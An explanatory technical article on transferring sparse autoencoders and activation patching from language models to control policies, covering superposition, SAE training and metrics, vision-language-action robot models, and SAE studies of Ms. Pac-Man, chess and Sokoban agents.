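# Applying sparse autoencoders and activation patching to control policies

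## Sparse autoencoders, activation patching and the policies they are applied to

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output by studying its activations, the numbers it computes in between. Each layer produces a list of activations, one per neuron, which the next layer takes as input. Two of the field's main tools are the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a layer's activations into parts that a person may be able to interpret one by one, and activation patching, which replaces an activation while the network runs and measures the effect on the output. Researchers developed both largely on language models, in papers published before 2025.

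A control policy is a network that maps an observation, such as a game screen or the angles of a robot's joints, to an action or a probability distribution over actions. Each action changes the next observation, so the policy runs in a closed loop with its surroundings. One full attempt at a task is called a rollout. Several groups have extended SAEs and activation patching from language models to policies, which output joystick moves or motor commands instead of words.

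### Superposition

Interpreting a layer neuron by neuron mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The explanation that motivated SAEs is superposition: a network may represent more quantities than it has neurons by giving each quantity its own direction across many neurons.

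Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a network small enough to draw. It has to squeeze five quantities through a layer of two neurons and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ holds the five quantities, $h$ the two activations and $x'$ the network's reconstruction of $x$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$. Each column of $W$ is a vector in the plane that gives the direction in which one quantity moves the activations. When all five quantities are nonzero most of the time, the trained network represents only the two most important ones, with vectors at right angles. At 80% sparsity (each quantity is zero 80% of the time), it represents four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it represents all five, with vectors that point to the corners of a pentagon.

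An example shows why sparsity matters. In a pentagon of arrows of length 1, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If only the first quantity is active, with value 1, reading the activations along its own arrow gives 1, and reading along either neighbour gives cos 72°, about 0.31, although both neighbours are inactive. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings but also lowers the true one. If the first and third quantities are both active with value 1, their arrows add up to a vector that points along the second. The reading along the second arrow is then 0.62, while the readings along the first and third are only 0.19 each. After the bias, only the second reading is still positive, although the second quantity is inactive. The scheme is therefore useful if such coincidences are rare.

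Two dimensions have room for few directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, but the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore, in principle, represent far more quantities than it has neurons, with little interference between them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with all quantities equally important. It distinguishes a partial phase, in which directions overlap and the network still leaves out some quantities, from a full phase, in which the network represents them all.

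How far this describes real networks is less settled. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy model. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. For example, a network may represent no more quantities than it has neurons, but store them along directions that do not line up with single neurons. In that case, as many directions as the layer has neurons would be enough to describe it, whereas superposition requires more.

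### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, separate network, trained on recorded activations of the first. It has to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units out of a large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard form as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

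where $x$ is now the vector of $d$ activations from the network under study. The first equation, the encoder, turns it into $n$ numbers $z$, most of them zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) and adds the results up to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A feature is one of these $n$ units together with its direction. The hope is that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

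Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero. For a feature of true strength $a$ whose direction has length 1 and overlaps with no other, the SAE minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The penalty therefore makes the SAE systematically understate every active feature. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active features directly. A variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number over a batch of examples. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*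 (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses BatchTopK on robot policies, with an average of 64 active features.

The expansion factor is the ratio $n/d$ of features to neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with factors from 1 (512 features) to 256 (131,072 features), and did most of their detailed work with a factor of 8.

Two numbers usually describe how well an SAE fits. One is the average count of active features, written L0. The other is the fraction of variance explained,

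$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation vector. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that returns the mean every time. A high value guarantees neither interpretable features nor an intact network. As Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time could rebuild everything perfectly, simply by keeping a separate feature for every possible activation, and nobody would learn anything from it. They also tested the reconstructions inside the model. With their largest SAE, of 16 million features, substituted into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. By a more lenient yardstick, the share of the damage from zeroing the layer that the SAE avoids, the same SAE scored 98.2%. What the SAE leaves out can evidently matter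 a good deal more than its size suggests.

Dead features never activate on the data tested. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and found that up to 90% of features were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains the dead features to predict whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reset dead features to match poorly reconstructed examples.

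Work on robots uses these recipes with much less data. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) covers more than 520 TopK SAEs on five robot policies, all with the same kind of extra loss term. Each SAE was trained on 500,000 activations, from about 10,000 passes through the policy with 50 action positions per pass. Bricken and colleagues had used 8 billion activations for a one-layer language model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a robot in a few simulated kitchens meets less variety than a large collection of text contains, but the gap is large enough that when a feature in a robot policy looks odd or specific to one scene, the small training set may be the reason.

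### Activation patching and the logit lens

An SAE gives a candidate description of a network's activations, but testing whether the network uses a given activation requires changing it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates activation patching with a language model whose answer changes from "Italy" to "France". The experiment could use one prompt that asks for the country of Rome and another that asks for the country of Paris.

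1. Run the model on the Paris prompt and store the activation of interest, say the output of one layer at the last word. This is the donor run.
2. Run the model on the Rome prompt without interference and note the output. The model should favour "Italy".
3. Run the Rome prompt again, as the recipient run, and write the stored activation over the model's own at the same place. Everything downstream of that place then recomputes from the new value.
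4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3.

If the model now answers "France", the activation carried information that was enough, in this context, to settle the country. If nothing changes, the information may sit elsewhere, or later layers may have compensated for the edit, which Ferrando and colleagues list among the known difficulties of the method. In their notation the effect of component $c$ is

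$$\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^{c}(x) = \tilde{h}))\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the output on the recipient's input, $f^{c}(x)$ the component's activation and $\tilde{h}$ the value written in its place. For "diff" researchers usually take the change in the logits (the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities) or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The substituted value can also be zero, an average or a noisy activation, and the choice affects what an experiment can show.

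An experimenter can patch just the part of a layer's activation that lies along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. An SAE supplies a list of directions to try, so the two tools can be used together. Ablation, which sets a feature to zero, and clamping, which holds it at a chosen value, are related interventions that don't need a donor activation.

The logit lens is a way to read an activation that takes less computation and involves no intervention. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that converts its last activation vector into logits, one for each entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "France" already has the highest logit halfway through the network, that is some evidence about where the model arrives at its answer. Multiplying a feature's direction by $W_U$ gives a list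 of the tokens that the feature promotes, which often suggests a name for the feature. The lens produces implausible readings in some language models, and researchers have trained small correction layers to fix this. Every version of the method depends on the network having outputs that a person can read.

### Three kinds of policy

A deep Q-network chooses its action from a fixed list of moves. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced it as a network that learns to play video games from screen pixels by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the designers reduced each 210 × 160 colour frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels and gave the network one output for each of the 18 joystick actions. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prints the code for a version in which four successive frames pass through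 three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns anywhere on the screen, and then through a layer of 512 neurons. Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward if the player makes that move now. The policy picks the move with the largest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves during training. Although the network contains no text, an experimenter can still patch the layer of 512 neurons and see whether the preferred move changes, much as with "Italy" and "France".

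For each motor, a continuous controller outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of choosing from a list of moves, and the robot executes a value drawn from the normal distribution they define. A patch can change the mean or the standard deviation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence still applies. If the patch moves the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, the divergence is $(\mu - \mu')^2 / (2\sigma^2)$, so the same shift produces a larger divergence when $\sigma$ is smaller. Some controllers output a weighted mixture of several normal distributions, including the three robot policies trained in *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Those three also take a written instruction as input, which many continuous controllers do not.

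A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs actions. Developers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. Much of the interpretability work on VLAs is on two models.

OpenVLA outputs seven discrete tokens at each step, one for each dimension of the arm's movement (*OpenVLA*, 2024): three for position, three for rotation and one for the state of the gripper (*SCALE*, 2026). Each token picks one of 256 bins into which the developers divided that dimension's range. The other model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, uses flow matching to generate an action chunk, a run of consecutive future actions with continuous values. A separate part of the network, the action expert, starts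 from random noise and turns it into the chunk over ten small correction steps (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). In its predecessor, π0, a chunk held 50 actions and the action expert accounted for about 300 million of 3.3 billion parameters (*π0*, 2024). Whether a policy outputs discrete tokens or continuous chunks affects how well it tolerates an SAE's reconstruction errors.

Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 8 on OpenVLA and 1 on π0.5. An SAE with a factor of 1 can find directions that do not line up with single neurons, but it cannot learn more directions than the layer has dimensions. If π0.5 holds its quantities in superposition, those SAEs are too small to separate them all.

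Much of the testing takes place in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark of 130 robot-arm tasks, each with a written instruction. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into four suites. Three vary only the spatial arrangement, the objects or the goal, and the fourth mixes these variations. The simulator automatically checks whether each task's logical condition for success is met, such as the bowl being on the plate, so researchers can run hundreds of rollouts with and without an intervention and compare the success rates.

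A VLA's motor commands have no vocabulary of their own, unlike its instructions. OpenVLA outputs actions as tokens, which overwrite the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model inside it. A logit lens on OpenVLA therefore returns a token, but that token stands for a bin number. The same 256 tokens serve all seven dimensions, so one token means a displacement in the first position and a rotation in the fourth. π0.5 first writes out a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". A separate part of the network, the action expert, then converts its activations into continuous numbers without using a vocabulary.

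VLAs are therefore only a partial test of whether methods from language models transfer to control. When an SAE finds a feature for "plate" in a VLA, the feature may come from the language model the VLA was built on, so we learn little from it about networks that never saw text. Deep Q-networks and language-free controllers avoid this problem, but they also tend to be far smaller. The Atari network above has about 1.7 million parameters and OpenVLA has 7 billion, so if a method succeeds on one and fails on the other, the cause could be either size or language.

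## Which assumptions from language models fail in a control policy

Researchers can apply SAEs and activation patching to any control policy whose activations they can read and overwrite, because neither method's mathematics depends on language. An SAE's training loss compares activations with their reconstruction, regardless of what the network uses them for. A patching experiment compares two outputs with a metric the experimenter chooses, so the outputs can be joystick moves or motor commands as well as tokens.

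Interpreting the results is harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Goyal, 2026) lists seven properties of language models that the standard tools rely on, including a single matrix that converts activations into vocabulary scores and a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) per output. By Goyal's count, vision-language-action models (VLAs) lack two to six of the seven, depending on their design, and the tools still return plausible numbers that no longer mean the same thing. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the mixture of inputs and outputs and to the separate parts that generate actions from noise.

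Jin and colleagues name two properties of language models that do not transfer cleanly to VLAs. First, researchers can name a language model's feature by reading its direction through the vocabulary or by looking at the texts that activate it most. Second, they can generate and check such explanations automatically for very many features, because the examples are text. A VLA does something recognisable, such as placing a bowl, only after many correct steps, so checking an explanation requires rollouts, which are resource-intensive. Patching experiments and SAE training depend on further assumptions about inputs, measures of effect and data.

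### Outputs are words

Most language models are transformers, in which every component adds its output to a running total. The matrix $W_U$ then converts the final total into logits. Since a matrix acts on each term of a sum separately, a researcher can calculate how much one component $c$ contributes to the logit of a token $w$ (apart from a normalisation step just before the matrix):

$$A = f^{c}(x)\,W_{U[:,w]}$$

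Here $W_{U[:,w]}$ is the column of $W_U$ that belongs to $w$. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution.

The calculation still works at the last layer of a control policy. In the Atari network, the last matrix converts 512 activations into Q-values, so multiplying a direction in that layer by the matrix gives the direction's contribution to the Q-value of each joystick move. In a continuous controller with a linear last layer, the same product gives its contribution to the mean action for each motor. But a feature's effect on a move is a poor guide to what the feature represents. Two features that both raise the Q-value of "left" may respond to different things, one to an enemy on the right and the other to a reward on the left, and we cannot tell them apart from the product alone.

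A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so $W_U$ can be applied at any layer. The Atari network's convolutional layers differ in size from its last layer, so its final matrix cannot multiply their activations. In such a network, the logit lens can only show the final layer's effect on moves.

Researchers can still use a vocabulary to interpret some directions in vision-language-action models (VLAs). The vision-language model inside π0.5 keeps its vocabulary, and Jin and colleagues used it to pick out directions associated with words for red and yellow. Only an intervention can show whether those directions influence the robot's movements as the words suggest.

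### Two inputs can differ in one place

The prompts about Rome and Paris differ in one word. If both names take up the same number of tokens, each position in the donor run has the same role as the corresponding position in the recipient run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends making such pairs by swapping the key tokens for similar ones of equal length. The experimenter can then choose which fact to vary and use patching to find activations that carry the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show why this control is useful. A donor prompt about the Louvre helps to find where the model processes the landmark, whereas one in Italian helps to find where it processes the language of the text.

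Camera images rarely come in pairs that line up position by position. Moving a cup ten centimetres to the left changes the pixels where the cup was, where it is now and around its shadow. A position in the network that covers the cup in the donor image may cover bare table in the recipient image, so copying one position can leave the recipient with two cups or none. Joint readings do line up, because the third number always belongs to the third joint, but bending the elbow also moves the hand and changes the view from a wrist camera. Changing only the elbow reading therefore creates an input that no real robot would produce.

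A simulator or game emulator reduces the problem because it can rebuild a scene with one object changed. But two rollouts that start from almost the same state diverge, and by step 40 one arm may be closing its gripper while the other is still approaching. For this reason, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which applies patching to three VLAs, uses only the first timestep of each rollout, when the robot is in the same state in both runs and both objects are in view. These patches therefore cannot test what happens in later phases, such as grasping.

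With a VLA, an experimenter can also keep the images and joint readings fixed and change only the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, did this with recorded observations, for example by replacing "left" with "right". This restores the controlled comparison for the language input, but it reveals little about how the policy processes an object that has moved. Policies without language input don't allow this, so experimenters must use a simulator or accept pairs that differ in many ways at once.

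### A logit difference measures the effect

The difference between two answers' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses this measure on a task where a language model must choose between two names. The average difference is about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because a component can easily shift it by a fixed amount, whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

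A policy that chooses from a list of moves still has alternatives to compare. The difference between the Q-values of "left" and "right" can replace the logit difference, although it measures a difference in expected reward instead of a ratio of probabilities. OpenVLA also chooses among tokens, but its action tokens represent numbered bins on a scale. Both the logit difference and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treat these bins as unrelated labels. Moving the same amount of probability from bin 100 to bin 101 or to bin 200 can therefore produce the same score, even though bin 101 commands almost the same motion as bin 100 and bin 200 commands a very different one.

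A continuous controller has no rival answer to subtract. The KL divergence between normal distributions remains available, but its dependence on the standard deviation $\sigma$ can mislead. Consider a patch that moves a motor's mean by 0.2 in each of two policies and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged:

$$\sigma = 0.1:\quad \frac{0.2^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 2.0 \qquad\qquad \sigma = 0.5:\quad \frac{0.2^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 0.08$$

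The first score is 25 times the second, yet if both robots execute the mean, the patch changes their commands by the same amount. The divergence measures how easily someone could tell the patched distribution from the original by looking at samples, but it is a poor guide to movement when $\sigma$ differs between policies or between moments. π0.5 turns random noise into an action chunk, so it doesn't provide a mean and standard deviation to put into the formula.

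The most direct alternative is the action distance, the length of the difference between the original and patched action vectors. Some researchers report the cosine similarity instead, including *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose the original action is (0.1, 0), a small movement to the right:

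| Patched action | Action distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.20 | −1 |

The patch in the first row made the movement ten times as large without changing its direction, so cosine similarity shows no effect. A high cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two actions are the same unless the researchers also report the actions' sizes. Action distance has a different weakness because it adds up unlike quantities. A change in the gripper's command may decide whether the robot drops a bowl, while an equally large change in position may not matter when the arm is far from any object.

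Wulff and Cangelosi patch π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, and measure the effect with the loss used to train the models' action-generating parts. This loss is the squared error between the direction in which the policy moves a noisy action and the direction that leads to the recorded demonstration. It changes only if the patch moves the prediction closer to the demonstration or further from it. They point out that this measure can show that language influences the action, and where, but not that the policy interprets an instruction correctly.

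Experimenters can also supply the missing rival themselves. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses scenes with two objects. It runs the policy a second time on the original scene, with an instruction to pick up the other object, and treats the resulting trajectory as a reference. All trajectories are calculated from the predicted actions. Let $p$ be the patched trajectory minus the original one, and $r$ the reference minus the original. The effect of a patch is then

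$$E = \frac{p \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

The dot product $p \cdot r$ counts only the part of the shift that lies along $r$. $E$ is 1 if the patch moves the trajectory all the way to the reference and 0 if it has no effect in that direction. Zhang and Nanda scale the logit difference similarly, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch fully restored the original answer.

Like the logit difference, $E$ measures only the chosen contrast. If the reference lies 10 cm to the right and a patch moves the hand 5 cm to the right and 20 cm up, $E$ is 0.5, the same as without the upward movement. The method also requires a clear alternative to use as the reference. A robot arm that can reach for one of two objects has one, but the choice is less obvious for a controller that keeps a walking robot upright.

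None of these measures captures what the robot eventually does. To measure that, researchers run the policy and calculate either the distance between the original and patched paths or the share of rollouts that succeed. Path distance is a continuous score in centimetres, but unless researchers allow for delays, a robot that follows the same path half a second later can score as if it had taken a different one. Task success matters most to users but provides the least information about the motion. Jin and colleagues, for example, found feature edits that made π0.5 lift a bowl several centimetres higher while every trial still succeeded. Success rates are also noisy. With 50 rollouts and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance.

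Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no measures can hide components that contribute to an answer without deciding it. They consider these measures better for confirming a hypothesis than for finding one. Searching with a continuous measure and then checking whether the robot completes the task seems sensible for control policies too.

### Training data are varied

An SAE can learn separate features for two things only if they sometimes vary separately in its training data. Suppose two perpendicular unit directions are always active together, each with strength $a$. Two separate features give an L1 penalty of $2\lambda a$. Merging them into one unit-length feature midway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda a$. TopK has a similar effect, because the merged feature uses one of the $k$ places instead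 of two. In a large collection of text, bowls appear with and without plates. But if a plate stands in the same spot in every recording of a task, the training objective does not favour separate features for the plate and its position.

Robot datasets can be much less varied than their size suggests. The dataset that Wulff and Cangelosi used contains about 101,000 steps, but they come from 378 demonstrations of only 10 tasks. Consecutive steps are nearly identical. For example, the cameras on the real robot of Jin and colleagues record 30 images per second, so a hand moving at 10 cm per second covers about 3 mm between images. Holding out random frames therefore tests an SAE on near copies of its training data. Holding out whole rollouts or tasks gives a fairer test.

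The assumption that features are sparse may also fail. Most concepts are absent from most texts, but a gripper always has a height and a degree of opening. "Toy Models of Superposition" found that quantities that were nonzero most of the time did not share neurons in superposition. If policies behave similarly, their most important quantities may already have their own directions, leaving an SAE less to disentangle. An SAE may also represent such a quantity awkwardly, for example by splitting height into several features that each cover part of the range.

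The policy's own behaviour limits the data further. A policy that nearly always succeeds rarely drops a bowl, so an SAE trained on its rollouts has few examples to learn a dropped-bowl feature from. If the SAE has learned that feature from other data, the feature may look dead on these rollouts only because no bowl is dropped. Most of a language model's training text is written before the model exists, so it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

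This assumption depends less on language than the others discussed here. A language model trained on ten sentence templates would have the same problem, and a policy for a game with randomly generated levels would have less of it. More varied rollouts, including some with deliberate disturbances, should recover much of what is missing.

### One forward pass is a complete test

Patching experiments on language models usually score the next token. Text generation involves a loop, as control does, since each token becomes part of the next input. But the experimenter can ignore that loop because a single token, such as "France", can be a meaningful answer, whereas a single motor command seldom means much on its own.

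A policy may need several forward passes to produce one output. OpenVLA generates its seven action tokens one after another, and π0.5's action expert runs ten times to produce a chunk, so the experimenter must decide which passes to patch. Policies also differ in how much of a rollout one output covers. In the real-robot experiments of Jin and colleagues, π0.5 produced 50 actions at a time and a rollout lasted up to 300 steps, so six chunks covered a full rollout. OpenVLA produces a new action at every step.

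The greater difficulty is feedback. Suppose a patch adds 1 cm to every movement of a robot's hand. If the policy corrects half of the existing error at each step, the error $e_t$, in centimetres, follows

$$e_{t+1} = 0.5\,e_t + 1$$

The error starts at zero, grows to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 cm, and levels off at 2 cm. If the policy ignores its observations and replays a fixed motion, the error grows by 1 cm per step and reaches 50 cm after 50 steps. A test on recorded observations shows the same 1 cm shift for both policies.

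Feedback can also turn a small error into a complete stop. Jin and colleagues describe this in OpenVLA when an SAE's reconstruction replaces an early layer's activations. The policy outputs an action close to zero, so the robot stays where it is. The next observation is then almost unchanged, and the policy outputs nearly the same action again.

Patching on recorded observations isolates the immediate effect on the action, while patching throughout a rollout also includes the policy's responses to situations that the patch created, some of which may be unlike anything in its training data. A failed rollout therefore doesn't show that the activation mattered at every step, or even at the moment of failure. Jin and colleagues raise this concern about their own interventions. To examine it, they suppressed features in π0.5's action expert for 10 steps, 30 steps or the whole rollout, and the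 robot succeeded far more often with the shorter interventions. Short edits, with the policy running freely before and after, help connect the immediate effect on the action to the effect over a whole rollout.

π0.5 starts each action chunk from random noise, so two runs of the unmodified policy can produce different actions from the same observation. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses the same noise in both runs of a pair, so that differences in the predicted action come from the patch. In a rollout, the observations still diverge once the robot moves differently, even with the same noise. Repeated rollouts of the unmodified policy with different noise show how much its path varies without a patch. A patch that changes the path by less than that has no clear effect on the robot's behaviour.

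## Sparse autoencoders trained on game-playing and other language-free policies

Few researchers have trained SAEs on policies that never saw text, and most of them worked with games. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained SAEs on 24 deep Q-networks that play Ms. Pac-Man.

### Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, players eat dots in a maze while ghosts chase them, and a power-up makes the ghosts edible for a short time. DuPlessie's networks are about half the size of the Atari network described earlier, with fewer than 880,000 parameters. Every five frames, each network receives a single colour frame and selects one of nine joystick positions. The game is deterministic, so a network could memorise a good sequence of moves. To prevent this, DuPlessie made the previous move repeat 25% of the time, and during training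 also replaced some moves with random ones. After 20,000 games of training, the networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points.

Each network then played another 20,000 games to supply the activations for its own SAE. The SAEs take their input from a layer of 512 neurons and have 2,048 features, of which the TopK rule keeps 50 active on every frame. DuPlessie counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 2,500 games, and by that count 70–85% of the features were dead. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, there were fewer live features than the layer has neurons.

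Dead features also affect the live ones. The SAE fills its 50 places on every frame, so if $L$ features are live, the average live feature fires on a share $50/L$ of frames:

| Dead features | Live features | Average firing rate of a live feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,048 | 2.4% |
| 70% | 614 | 8.1% |
| 75% | 512 | 9.8% |
| 80% | 410 | 12.2% |
| 85% | 307 | 16.3% |

DuPlessie considers a feature unlikely to be readable if it fires on more than roughly 10% of frames or on fewer than 0.1%. With 80% of features dead, the average live feature is above the upper limit, but a few features that are nearly always active can raise that average. If 20 of the 410 live features fired on every frame, the other 390 would share the remaining 30 places and fire on an average of 7.7% of frames. DuPlessie finds a large fraction of the live features between the two limits.

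Feature 748 fires on 7.97% of frames, most strongly when the player is leaving the bottom-right corner just after taking the power-up there. It discourages moves down or to the right and encourages some moves up or to the left. This makes sense because the player has already eaten much of what was on the right.

Feature 63 fires on 0.56% of frames, in two situations. In the more common one, the player is heading for the power-up in the top-right corner, and the feature encourages moving up and right. In the other, an edible ghost is in the upper right, and the feature encourages moving right, discourages left and weakly discourages up. DuPlessie considers this a puzzling failure of the SAE, which had well over a thousand unused features available to separate the two situations. It may be less of a failure than it seems, because both situations have something to eat in the upper right and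 a broader description might cover them. The reversed effect on "up" is harder to explain. If only a matrix lay between the SAE and the Q-values, a feature would always push a given move the same way, so there is probably a nonlinear step in between.

DuPlessie's earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, covers a single network, with about 80% dead features. Live feature 1410 fires when the player is losing the last life, wherever that happens. The game ignores the joystick at that point, so DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept even though it brought no benefit in training. Recognising this moment earns no points, but it reduces the network's training error, because a deep Q-network learns by predicting future reward and the correct prediction once the last life is gone is zero for every move.

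The finding in the 2026 paper's title comes from plotting each network's average score against its number of live features. The weakest networks tend to have very few or very many live features, and the best tend to have a moderate number. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points has $R^2 = 0.332$ (0.268 when adjusted for the number of fitted terms) and $p = 0.0146$, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in score. DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs of good networks may be capturing the "true" number of features the game requires.

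Twenty-four networks are too few to support that. DuPlessie trained only one SAE per network, so we cannot tell how much the live count would change with a different random start. The count also depends on how the network plays, because DuPlessie trained and tested each SAE on its own network's games. A network that loses quickly encounters less of the maze, so its features have fewer chances to fire. That could explain why some weak networks have few live features, but not why others have many. DuPlessie initially expected networks with more live features to play better. If DuPlessie chose to fit a curve after seeing the points, the p-value overstates the evidence.

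The inspected features show that an SAE can find some interpretable features in a language-free policy, but not how common such features are. DuPlessie writes that most features with suitable firing rates were interpretable and a large minority were not. That claim is based on inspecting several features by hand, without a count or a second judge.

### Why most features were dead

DuPlessie's explanation is that a small game requires few concepts, so additional features have nothing to represent. If that is right, the number of live features should depend on the game rather than the SAE, and an SAE with 4,096 features should still have about 410 live ones. If it had about 820, the cause would more likely be the training procedure.

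An SAE trained on a network that plays a richer game seems to use more of its features. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained one on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Like DuPlessie's, this SAE has 2,048 features. It takes 256 activations as input, and about 73 features are active at a time. Only 153 features, or 7.5%, fired less than 0.1% of the time, and 177 fired more than 10% of the time. A game-playing network therefore need not leave most features dead, but the difference between the games may not be the reason, because Poupart's SAE was also trained differently. It uses an L1 penalty instead of TopK, and an extra loss that separates what a good and a bad continuation of the same position share from what distinguishes them.

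Correlated training frames, a problem in robot data too, could also keep the number of live features low. Every game of Ms. Pac-Man starts the same way, so 20,000 games may contain far fewer distinct situations than one would expect, and an SAE can reconstruct a narrow range of activations with few features. In one check of the networks' play, DuPlessie gave them no control for the first ten seconds of a game, which led to positions unlike any in their training. Training new SAEs on such games and counting their live features would show how much the lack of variety matters.

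The simplest explanation is poor SAE training. A TopK SAE updates only the top 50 features, so a feature that never ranks among them never improves. Gao and colleagues used an extra loss term to counter this, and without a remedy up to 90% of their features were dead even on language models. DuPlessie describes no remedy, so 70–85% dead features is roughly what one would expect whatever the network had learned. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), by contrast, includes an extra loss term of this kind in its SAEs for robot policies. The lack of a remedy in DuPlessie's training would also explain why feature 63 covers two situations, because features that receive no updates are effectively unavailable to take over one of them.

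The layer may also contain little superposition, in which case an SAE does not need more features than the layer has neurons. Some evidence for this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies a network of 1.29 million parameters that keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board. It trains SAEs with 16 to 64 times as many features as channels and finds that every interpretable feature already existed in a single channel. It compares channels with SAE features by F1 score, which combines precision (how often the concept is present when the feature fires) with recall (how often the feature fires when the concept is present). For "the player moves left next", the channel scored 85.1% and the SAE feature 76.2%. Across the move features, the channels scored 5.9 points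 higher on average.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found that such a network also stores its plans in individual channels. A high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box there in that channel's direction. But the Sokoban network's activations are laid out as a map, so a channel needs to represent only what is happening, not where. The 512 neurons in DuPlessie's networks have no such layout and must represent both, which makes superposition more likely. Checking whether single neurons match situations as well as the SAE's features do would help settle this for Ms. Pac-Man.

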